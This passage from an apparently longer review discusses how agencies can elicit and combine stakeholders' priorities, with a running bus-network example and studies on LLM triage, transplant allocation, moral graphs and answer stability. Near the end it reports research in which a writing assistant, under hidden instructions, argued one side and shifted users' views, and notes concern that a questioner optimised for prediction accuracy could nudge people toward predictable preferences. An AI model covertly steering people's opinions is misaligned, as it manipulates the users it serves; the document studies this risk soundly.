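Even a correct description of Ana's priorities is useless if the model doesn't follow it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in emergency triage, where the model must decide whether to send a patient to hospital immediately. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only about 48% of clear emergencies, while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues asked whether the underlying model had failed to recognise emergencies or had given too little weight to the harm of missing them.

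Suppose missing an emergency is k times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, and the chance of an emergency is p. Keeping the patient at home then has an expected cost of p × k, and sending them to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p. Hospital is the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 10, the model should send anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers asked each model for p and for its decision in separate conversations. They then calculated the value of k that best explained its decisions. They did this without stating any priorities, and again with seven stated values of k ranging from 1/100 to 100. The test covered 1,248 written cases and 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

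All the models were good at ranking patients by risk, but with no stated priorities, their implied values of k varied widely. Stating a value of 5 or 10 raised the share of clear emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught by about 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. (GPT-5-mini was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, but the researchers could not reproduce the service itself.)

GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering mostly followed the stated values closely. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme values.

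A muted response of this kind could lead to Ana's route being cut. Suppose the agency tells a model that cutting a route someone depends on is five times as bad as keeping one that nobody depends on. The model should then keep any route with more than a one-in-six chance that someone depends on it. If it acts as if the ratio were two, it will cut every route where that chance is below one in three, including one where it is 25%.

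The agency could instead ask the model only for the probability and apply the cut-off itself. But most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a stated 25% might be too high or too low. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from cases that local experts have reviewed. In the bus example, planners would check who depends on a sample of routes, then pick the cut-off with the lowest total error, counting each wrongly cut route as five routes kept unnecessarily.

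## Combining the priorities of several stakeholders

Even a model that follows Ana's priorities perfectly can't choose the town's bus network, because her neighbours' priorities count too. The agency has to decide whom to ask, how to compare one person's weights with another's, and which rule to use to turn everyone's weights into one plan. Each of these decisions can change which plan is selected.

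### Whom to ask

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026), an energy-planning study from Germany, shows one way to find stakeholders. The team compared ways to supply a large university campus with carbon-free energy. They listed people and groups with an interest in the decision, then used their first interviews to check and extend the list. The 16 people they interviewed included managers, building staff, student and staff representatives, and people from energy suppliers, the state agency that owns the buildings and a climate group.

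Only 12 of the 16 took part in the second round, mostly because the others lacked time. Two of the 12 answered jointly, which left 11 sets of weights. The two energy suppliers had helped shape the list of objectives but did not return, so they had no say in how much each objective counted.

A transit agency that used this method would probably hear from the hospital and the disability group, which a random sample of residents could miss. But it would still have to decide how much weight to give each representative. If one person represents 3,000 students and another represents a dozen shopkeepers, a simple average gives their answers equal weight.

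### Putting weights on one scale

Suppose the agency has asked three riders. Ana wants to keep her outer route, while Ben and Carla live near the main road. These are their weights, first as the Bradley-Terry model estimated them and then scaled to add up to 1:

| Rider | Estimated weights: frequency, coverage, low fares | Scaled weights: frequency, coverage, low fares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
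| Ben | 8, 7, 5 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Carla | 9, 8, 3 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 |

Plan A has frequent buses and plan B has full coverage, at the same fare. If the agency adds up the estimated weights, plan A wins by 18 to 17. But the overall size of a rider's weights reflects only how consistently that rider chooses, so Ben and Carla would have more influence than Ana just because they answered more consistently. With the scaled weights, plan B wins by 1.25 to 1.10.

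Scaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Ana might lose her job without her route, whereas Carla might only want a shorter wait. Their choices show how each ranks the plans, but not whether Ana's loss would be greater than Carla's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

The agency could work out what each rider would pay and add up the dollars, but this tends to give richer riders more influence. Suppose the weight for low fares represents the value of a one-dollar fare cut. Ana would then pay $2.00 a ride for full coverage and Carla would pay $2.67, although coverage makes up a larger share of Ana's weights. Carla's figure is higher because she cares less about fares, perhaps because she can easily afford them.

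### When averaging and voting disagree

Using the scaled weights, the three riders would score the plans as follows. Plan C is the earlier compromise, with 60% of the frequency gain and 60% of the coverage gain:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Carla | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Ben and Carla each prefer plan A to plan B by 0.05, and Ana prefers B by 0.25. If these are the only plans available, a majority vote selects A because each person's preference counts equally, however strong it is. Averaging selects B because Ana's strong preference outweighs the two weak ones.

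Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Ben claimed to care only about frequency, plan A's average would rise to 0.57 and plan B's would fall to 0.30, so plan A, which he prefers, would win. In a majority vote between two plans, he could not gain by lying.

Plan C removes the disagreement. All three riders prefer it to A, two of them prefer it to B, and it has the highest average. The agency might do more good by looking for plans like C than by arguing about the rule.

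### Decisions and outcomes

In an older approach called *virtual democracy*, a program learns each stakeholder's preferences, predicts how they would judge the options in a new case, and combines the predictions. Lee and colleagues' 2019 project WeBuildAI dealt with food rescue, the work of passing surplus food to people who need it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) counts WeBuildAI as virtual democracy. Other researchers tried the approach for self-driving cars and kidney exchange. These projects used older machine-learning methods and chose from fixed options, so their software could not have come up with plan C.

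Virtual democracy is meant for individual decisions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about such decisions confuse means with ends. Their example is the US system for allocating lungs, which ranks patients with a weighted formula. To help set the weights, members of the public compared patient attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and said which should matter more. Someone who chooses distance may really be worried about organs deteriorating on the way. They would then have to guess how a greater weight for distance would affect patients across the country.

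Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people which results they wanted from the whole system, then had a computer find a policy that would produce them. A transit agency could similarly ask Ana about the average wait and the share of residents near a stop, rather than whether Elm Street or Oak Street should have the bus.

Questions about outcomes can miss objections to how an agency reaches them. Ana may think the agency should keep a promise it made to her street, even if breaking it would shorten the average wait, but a table of town-wide results would not include the broken promise.

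### How the heart-transplant study asked

Working with clinical experts, Zilberstein and colleagues chose six outcomes for heart transplants:

- years of life gained per donated heart
- one-year survival among waiting patients who don't get a transplant
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients whose biology makes them hard to match
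- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two sets of outcomes side by side, in percentages and in numbers of people. In one example, option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

The first phase of questioning used up to 30 cutting-plane questions. If the range of possible weights was still too wide, a second phase searched for the person's favourite among millions of hypothetical options.

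The researchers built the options so that the squares of each option's levels add up to 1, which means that more of one outcome requires less of another. Under a linear utility, a person's favourite option then has levels in the same proportion as their weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. If frequency and coverage were the only outcomes, Ana's favourite would have a coverage level of 0.89 and a frequency level of 0.45, because she counts coverage twice as heavily as frequency.

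Nobody could look through millions of options, so the algorithm eliminates most of them without asking:

1. It discards every option that can't be the favourite, given the answers from the first phase.
2. It draws a small random sample from the rest and has the person sort the sample through pairwise comparisons.
3. It discards all the options that can't beat the winner under any weights that fit this order.
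4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until few options remain, then finds the favourite by direct comparison.

If the answers contain no mistakes, each round is expected to remove at least half of the remaining options.

### Who answered

The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. Of these, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, 18 gave their ethnicity only as White, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The study does not report whether any were patients or transplant doctors. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is about the number of large transplant centres in the country, but the participants did not represent those centres.

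The 26 people answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Another 22 people, nearly half of those who started, quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Those who quit may have been busier than the others, less interested, or less sure of what they wanted. A transit agency using the same survey could easily lose riders who work two jobs and keep those with more time and interest.

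Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each person's weights and averaged them. The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 for the rate among biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for the rate among socially disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for distance. The averages don't show how much people disagreed. The weight for biologically disadvantaged patients had a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than its average, so a few people probably gave this priority a lot of weight and most gave it very little.

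Averaging stakeholders' weights is convenient when utilities are linear, because a policy's score under the average weights equals the average of its scores under each stakeholder's weights. The policy that scores best under the average weights therefore has the highest average score across the group. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible, including ones that protect fairness or discourage people from misreporting preferences.

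### Whether the weights predicted choices

After the survey, each participant answered 10 more questions with randomly chosen options. Participants' own weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". The researchers also report 93.6% with a margin of 0.1, which counts a wrong prediction as correct if the model scored the two options within 0.1 of each other. The 80.0% figure is the better measure of how often the weights pick the option a person would pick.

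Participants could also explain their choices in words, and 13 did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these people's explanations and earlier answers to three language models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a small Mistral model) and compared their predictions with those of the linear weights:

| Predictor | Correct predictions for the 13 people |
|---|---|
| Linear weights | 82.3% |
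| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| The same, with the linear model's weights and prediction as a hint | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear weights for clear cases, language model with the hint for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

No language model beat the linear weights. The last row is the most informative because it differs from the first only in close cases, where an explanation should help most. Even there, the language models did worse than the weights.

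However, only thirteen people took the test, answering 130 questions in total, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is just four answers. Larger language models might also have done better. The result gives an agency no reason to replace linear weights with a language model, but it is only weak evidence that explanations contain nothing useful.

### The resulting policy

Zilberstein and colleagues then looked for a policy that would score well under the average weights. Using records from January to March 2019, they calculated the best possible allocation of hearts with hindsight, and trained a neural network to imitate it. They tested the network in a simulation based on real donors and patients from April to December of that year:

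| Policy | Years of life gained per heart | Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | Average miles | Score relative to hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.66 |
| Always choose the patient who gains most years | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.92 |
| Policy trained on the elicited weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.95 |
| Hindsight optimum | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 1.00 |

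The hindsight optimum is the best result someone could achieve if they knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. Reaching 95% of it without that knowledge is impressive.

The result is weaker evidence about the value of asking people. A simple rule that maximises years of life reaches 0.92 without using anyone's weights. Using the elicited weights adds another 0.03, and their clearest effect is a higher transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities. The scores also depend on the average weights that the new policy was trained to satisfy, which the current policy was not designed to satisfy. Patients or surgeons might have given different weights, which could change how close each of the other three policies comes to the hindsight optimum. The years of life are also estimates from a statistical model, since nobody received a heart under the new policy.

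### When people reject the adding-up

All of this assumes that a good result on one outcome can make up for a bad result on another. Bergup and colleagues asked their stakeholders whether hypothetical energy plans with different strengths and weaknesses were equally good overall. The stakeholders "largely rejected" what an additive model implied.

Bergup and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sum with a formula called a weighted power mean. For two objectives, it is:

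score = (w₁ × v₁^γ + w₂ × v₂^γ)^(1/γ)

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the plan's results on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. The lower γ is, the less a good result can offset a bad one. The researchers set γ to 0.2.

Without fares, Ana's weights are 2/3 for coverage and 1/3 for frequency. Under a weighted sum, plan B scores 0.67 and the compromise plan C scores 0.60, so she should prefer B. With γ at 0.2, plan C still scores 0.60 but plan B drops to 0.13, because it doesn't improve frequency. The weights are the same in both calculations, so an agency that measured them perfectly could still pick the wrong plan if it assumed the wrong γ.

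The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a sum predicts people's choices, while Bergup and colleagues asked people whether they accepted what a sum implies. People may reject a principle and still choose roughly in line with it, especially if few of the options are terrible on any outcome. The linear weights also mispredicted about a fifth of the clear choices, and some of those errors may come from people who refused a trade-off. The participants also differed, since most people in the energy study worked or studied on the campus or had an official role in running it, which may have made them less willing to give up on an objective. An agency can ask its riders a few of Bergup and colleagues' questions before it decides whether to use a sum.

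### Keeping people's rankings separate

Bergup and colleagues used an energy model to generate 691 plans, designed to vary on the objectives that stakeholders had named. They then ranked all the plans separately for each of the 11 stakeholders instead of averaging the weights. No plan was in everyone's top 10%, and the cheapest plan made the top 10% for only three people.

In the separate rankings, every plan in anyone's top 10% used the geothermal plant and the data centre's waste heat at full capacity. People disagreed mainly about heat pumps and boilers that burn biomethane or wood pellets. People with similar rankings did not belong to the same institutional groups, so a student representative's priorities were not necessarily closest to those of other students.

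A transit agency could likewise generate hundreds of networks and find the routes that appear in all of the riders' favourite ones. It could commit to those routes and hold public meetings about the rest. This wouldn't produce a final decision, but it would show which parts of the network people disagree about, and averaging their preferences would hide that.

### Asking which value is wiser

Some researchers combine people's views in words instead of numbers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose *moral graph elicitation*, a method for guiding the behaviour of AI systems. They argue against averaging or voting on values for two reasons. Values depend on context, so a rule that suits a city may not suit a village. People also learn, and an average would reflect "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

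The method starts with a hard case, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot for advice about an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what they would focus on in that situation. If someone replies with a slogan, the model asks about meaningful choices they have made. The model keeps only the considerations that the person values for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend needs it to be open, but they value being able to talk intimately there.

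The model writes the result on a *values card*. In the abortion case, one card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience. These two values are easier to reconcile than "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader".

Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that context. One value counts as wiser if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, for instance because it includes what mattered about the other or balances it against something else. The *moral graph* records these judgments as links from one card to another, and the values that people judge wisest rank highest.

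Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive cases. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

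As with automated interviews, good ratings don't show that the result is accurate. The method also still involves counting how many participants judge one card wiser than another. In Ana's town, one card might be about noticing who would be stranded without a bus, and another about noticing how long waits shape people's days. Riders could agree that a third card balances the two and still disagree about how many more minutes they should wait to keep an outer route. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach is not best suited to situations that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and cutting one route to pay for another is close to such a situation.

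### Writing statements for groups

Fish and colleagues use a language model to write new options. They point out that the 2016 Brexit referendum offered only two choices, so voters could not select an option in between, even if one would have had much more support. In their method, *generative social choice*, people describe their views in their own words. The model then predicts how well a given statement would represent a given person, and writes statements that a group of people would endorse.

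Suppose 100 riders have described what they want and the agency wants five statements that represent them. Each statement should represent 20 riders. The procedure chooses a group of 20 riders and a statement together, so that the least satisfied rider in the group is as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those riders aside and repeats the process with the remaining riders until everyone has a statement.

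Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure guarantees fair representation. If 20 or more riders all rate their assigned statements below some level, there is no other statement that all of them would rate at or above that level. The proof assumes that the model does both jobs perfectly. The guarantee also covers only groups of at least 20, so if just six of the 100 riders live on Ana's street, the list may leave out their views.

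To test a real model, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy. GPT-4o read each person's answers and their ratings of four statements, then predicted their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Writing statements was harder because GPT-4o struggled to work out which people would agree with one another, although it could write a good statement for a given group. Fish and colleagues therefore used a standard clustering algorithm to group people, much as Handa and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the comparisons and a language model to word them.

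They then showed the five finished statements to 100 new people and matched each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two points on the scale, and only one rated it below "well". Because these people were new, the statements could not have just repeated their own words. But each person was judging the statement matched to them, so the result shows that the five statements covered the range of opinion, not that people could accept one another's statements.

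*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a later paper in this line of research, likens choosing the statements to electing a committee, with statements as the candidates. A committee can include opposing views, but a town with 18 buses can run only one network, so the work of Tessler and colleagues (2024) is closer to what the agency needs. Fish and colleagues report that Tessler's system writes candidate statements for a whole group and uses a voting rule to choose among them, and that participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators. Even so, all of Ana's neighbours might endorse "nobody should lose their only bus" without saying how much longer they would wait on the main road to make that possible.

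## Whether people give the same answers again

If Ana would have picked a different plan a week later, her weights partly depend on which day the agency asked, and no rule for combining riders' priorities corrects for this. *Response stability* is the share of a person's answers that match their most common one when researchers ask the same question several times. If Ana sees the same two plans ten times and picks the coverage plan eight times, her stability is 80%.

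With two options, the figure can't fall below 50%, and it overstates consistency when there are few repeats. A rider who answered by tossing a coin would score 75% on average over three repeats, because at least two of three tosses always match, but about 59% over twenty. The agency should therefore not compare its figures directly with those from a study that repeated questions more often.

### Why an answer changes

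Ana might not have been paying attention. If she misread a plan or clicked the left-hand option just to finish, we can't infer her priorities from that answer.

She might also find the two plans about equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, with weights of 1 for frequency and 2 for coverage, she would pick full coverage over frequent buses 73% of the time. If the agency asked her twice, her answers would agree only 61% of the time, even though her weights had not changed.

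Or Ana might have changed her mind, perhaps after talking to a neighbour who can't drive or waiting half an hour at the main-road stop. In that case her later answer is the better guide, and an average of the two wouldn't match what she thought at either time.

The agency should ignore a careless answer, treat indifference as a near-tie, and update its picture of Ana after a real change of mind, but a single changed answer looks the same in all three cases. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that when people take a survey twice, some of the differences are real changes of opinion, so the results understate how reliably people answer. The two rounds are ten days apart in one of its surveys and two years apart in another, which leaves far more time for opinions to change.

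### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

The closest evidence to Ana's case comes from research on kidney transplants. In two studies, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated case.

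Three of the six comparisons were meant to be easy and three to divide people. This is one of the divisive ones from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

On one divisive case, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and their average stability (how often each person gave their usual answer) was 86.4%. Stability was 85.8% and 87.9% on the other two divisive cases, and at least 99% on the easy ones. In the first study, only one of the three supposedly divisive cases split opinion, and its stability was 89.7%. So on controversial cases, people gave a different answer from their usual one about 10% to 14% of the time, although the paper's summary gives a range of 10% to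 18%.

People varied widely around the averages. Some were close to 50% on a divisive case and others always gave the same answer, but only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the second study did so on all six cases. The researchers analysed only people who answered at least half of the questions, which left 52 of the 82 recruited for that study and 19 of the 30 recruited for the first. People who lose interest in a study may also answer less carefully, so the full groups could have been less stable.

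Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that people changed their answers because they were rushing. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In the case above, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for the usual one. But the researchers had already removed every session in which someone failed an attention check, so an ordinary survey would probably contain more careless answers.

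Having many features to compare did not explain the changes either, since people were 99% stable in one easy case where the patients differed on all five features. A better explanation was how close the two patients' scores were, which the researchers calculated by estimating each person's weights with the Bradley-Terry model. In the divisive cases, answers were less stable when the scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.54. This is partly circular, because the model gives two patients similar scores when a person keeps switching between them.

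### Do the weights change too?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers, then checked how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who always follows one rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

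People agreed with their earlier selves only about six percentage points more than with strangers, but the last row shows that most of the disagreement comes from the method. Models of even a perfectly consistent person disagree more than 11% of the time, because 60 answers are not enough to determine a decision rule. Real people's inconsistency accounts for the remaining seven to nine points.

The researchers take this gap as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. A simpler possible cause is that people kept the same weights but answered close calls inconsistently, which would also make their models disagree more than those of the simulated person, who never made a mistake.

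A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence. It analysed 404 people who had each completed three to five sessions of kidney decisions, about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers again found less stable answers in close cases, this time with weights estimated only from unrepeated comparisons. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time also agreed slightly less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests that some people's priorities did shift, since wavering over close calls should be as common after eight days as after two.

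To see who was changing, Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
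| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, whose importance kept shifting |

Because the split is at the median, about half of any group would count as less stable, however consistent they were. The differences in prediction are more informative. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for those in the first. Predictions for people in the last row also tended to get worse as they answered more questions after training. If Ana were one of them, the agency could not fix its predictions just by using a better model.

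### Is there a fixed preference underneath?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that Ana has fixed weights and occasionally chooses the lower-scoring plan by chance. Slovic argues instead that people often construct their preferences while they answer. In the early 1970s, he and Sarah Lichtenstein supported this view with experiments on gambles. Many people who chose a likely small win over an unlikely big one still demanded more money to give up the unlikely one. The gamble they seemed to prefer depended on whether the researchers asked for a choice or a price.

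Moral judgments can reverse in the same way. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people in total and found that switching between equivalent ways of asking could change which of two actions people judged more moral. Random error would make answers less consistent under both ways of asking, but it can't easily explain why people favoured one action under the first and the other under the second.

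Close cases are harder to interpret because both views predict that people will sometimes change their answers. If Ana has fixed weights, chance is most likely to change her answer when two plans score nearly the same. If she constructs her preference each time, she may think first of her neighbour on one day and of her own wait on another. The near-perfect stability of answers in the easy kidney cases doesn't show which view is right either, since someone who constructs a preference each time will reach the same answer if they find the same obvious reasons.

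For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans, who explained their kidney decisions aloud, including two comparisons from Boerstler and colleagues' research. Four of the 20 changed their opinion about whether a feature should count while they were giving their reasons. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life.

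Others had trouble deciding. In a comparison much like the one shown above, one participant described being in "a spot of indecisiveness" and decided by the years of life gained. Another felt that the positives and negatives cancelled out, and chose whoever had waited longest. Someone who settles a close choice by a single feature could easily use a different one next time. Six participants lacked confidence in their decisions, and several wanted to know more about the patients. If they filled in the missing facts differently on another day, their answers could change too.

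The interviews support the idea that some people work out their priorities as they answer. But each person took part only once, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted. Having to give reasons may also have prompted some of the changes.

Research on sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to let one person die to save several others, suggests that lasting changes of mind are uncommon over short periods. As Boerstler and colleagues report, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found that when people were asked again about a week later, 8% to 20% of them, depending on the dilemma, reversed their answer on whether someone should make the sacrifice. In a third round, a week after that, people who had reversed an answer before were more likely to do so again. Less than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

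The evidence suggests that people have stable views on clear cases but often have no settled view on hard ones. If Ana goes back and forth between two plans, the agency should probably not assume that more questions will uncover a precise weight. A range of weights may describe her preferences more accurately than any single number.

### What 86% stability means in practice

A stability of 86% sounds high, but it allows for a lot of disagreement between two answers. They agree if Ana gives her usual answer both times or departs from it both times. If s is her stability, and the answers are independent, the chance of agreement is

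s² + (1 − s)² = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

So she would contradict herself about one time in four. If the agency asked three times and took the majority, it would get her usual answer if she gave it at least twice:

s³ + 3s²(1 − s) = 0.64 + 0.31 ≈ 0.95

Two extra questions therefore cut the error from 14% to 5%. The benefit is smaller if some riders are more stable than others. Suppose half of them are 100% stable and half are 72% stable, which also averages 86%. Two answers would then agree 80% of the time, but the majority of three would match a rider's usual answer only 90% of the time. The extra questions don't help the first half, and the majority is still wrong about one time in five for the second half.

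Repeats also help less if Ana remembers her first answer and gives it again to seem consistent.

Unstable answers limit how accurate any predictor can appear. A predictor that always gave Ana's usual answer would match a single answer of hers 86% of the time, while her own second answer would match it 76% of the time. The predictor's normalised accuracy would be 0.86 / 0.76, or about 1.13, so even a score of 1 would leave room for improvement.

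Random changes distort a town-wide total less, because many of them cancel out. Suppose 60% of riders usually prefer plan B, and every rider has a 14% chance of departing from their usual answer. Plan B would then get about 57% of the answers. It would still win in a large survey, but its lead would look smaller than it is. Boerstler and colleagues rightly warn that this makes a narrow result hard to trust. And if a rider's answers decide something for that rider alone, such as which seats or services to offer them, other riders' answers can't cancel out the error.

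### Few repeat tests with language models

Researchers have hardly tested whether the preferences a language model elicits are stable. No published study seems to have had a model interview people twice about their priorities and then compared the results. Even Park and colleagues did not repeat their interviews.

The closest test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where people compared pairs of chatbot replies and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone were equally stable, that would correspond to a stability of about 80%, somewhat lower than in the divisive kidney cases. But these were opinions about chatbot replies, and ten people are too few for a reliable figure.

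Kim and colleagues followed three people through six or seven sessions with their question-asking interface. Several of the participants' preferences about how the interface should ask questions had settled by the second session. The level of polish they wanted kept changing until the fifth session for one person and the seventh for another. These results don't show whether people's priorities stayed the same, because they only concern how people like to be asked.

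A wrong prediction is hard to interpret when people have answered the questions only once. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults and treated their answers to 25 dilemmas as the truth that other models had to predict. When a model got an answer wrong, it may have misjudged the person, or the person may have answered differently from usual that day.

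A language model may not ask the same questions twice, which adds another source of instability. If it asks Ana about missed connections in one interview and about her neighbours in the next, her weights could differ even if she would answer every question the same way. To tell whether a difference comes from the questions or from Ana's answers, the agency could repeat some questions word for word in both interviews and let the model choose the rest.

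### Repeats, uncertainty and a second session

The agency can repeat a few comparisons per rider instead of asking every rider everything three times. If 200 riders each answer three of their comparisons twice, it gets 600 repeats, enough to see which trade-offs people waver over. It should swap the plans' positions the second time and put other questions in between, so riders are less likely to recall their first answer.

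Riders should also be able to say how sure they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people gave the same preference again in 73.9% of cases when they had first called a reply "much better", but in only 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. A transit agency would do better to keep Ana's slight preferences but give them less weight, because close calls show most precisely where her trade-off lies. It should also offer "about equally good" as an answer so that she doesn't have to invent a preference.

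A second session a week or so later can show whether Ana has changed her mind. If she gives a different answer, the questioner can show her both and ask what changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers need this explanation because choices alone, even over several sessions, don't reveal why someone's answer changed. If Ana says she has since tried the half-hourly bus and found it too slow, the agency should use her new answer. If she can't explain the difference, the agency should treat the two plans as nearly tied. The question must not suggest that she made a mistake, or she may invent a reason to defend one of her answers.

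An adaptive questioner also needs to revisit topics from the first session in the second. In Keswani and colleagues' 2024 simulations, questions chosen to suit a person's earlier priorities often lost their advantage once those priorities changed.

Many people drop out when a study asks them to return. In the larger kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. A town could ask only a random sample of riders to come back, and pay them enough that those with two jobs can afford to return.

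## Whether the answers reflect what people care about

Suppose the agency tells Ana about Rose, the 81-year-old left alone at a dark stop, every time it asks her to choose between coverage and low fares. Ana might pick coverage in every session, for a response stability of 100%, but her answers would partly reflect sympathy for Rose. Repeating a question reveals influences that vary between sessions, so it would not reveal the effect of a story Ana hears every time.

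Testing on held-out cases can also miss the problem. In the GATE experiment, participants judged these cases straight after the interview. If an interview moves someone towards coverage, it changes both the transcript and the later judgments, so the predictor can score well on a preference that the person didn't have before the interview.

### GATE's check for shifted answers

Li and colleagues looked for such an effect because earlier research had suggested that machine-learning systems might make people's behaviour easier to predict. Training a questioner to maximise accuracy could encourage this, since simple views are easier to predict than complicated ones.

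For each held-out case, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers from people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share from people who had written instructions instead. The two shares were usually close, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

But similar averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose 50 of 100 riders prefer the coverage plan before an interview. After questions about long waits, 15 of them switch to the frequency plan, and after questions about stranded neighbours, 15 other riders switch to the coverage plan. The number who prefer coverage is still 50, although 30 riders have changed their minds. An adaptive questioner could easily have this effect, because it asks different people about different things.

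The groups were also small, with about 90 people compared with 30 on the question of stealing bread. If opinion on a case was evenly divided, a gap of ten percentage points between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. A shift in the same direction across all 28 cases would probably have shown up, but a shift on a few of them might not have. The comparison group had just spent up to five minutes putting their views into words, which may also change people's views. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence against a large, uniform shift, but they would have had to question the same people before and after the interview to rule out individual changes.

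### Systems that push a view

Larger experiments have found that language models can change opinions, but researchers had instructed those models to take a side. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either for or against social media.

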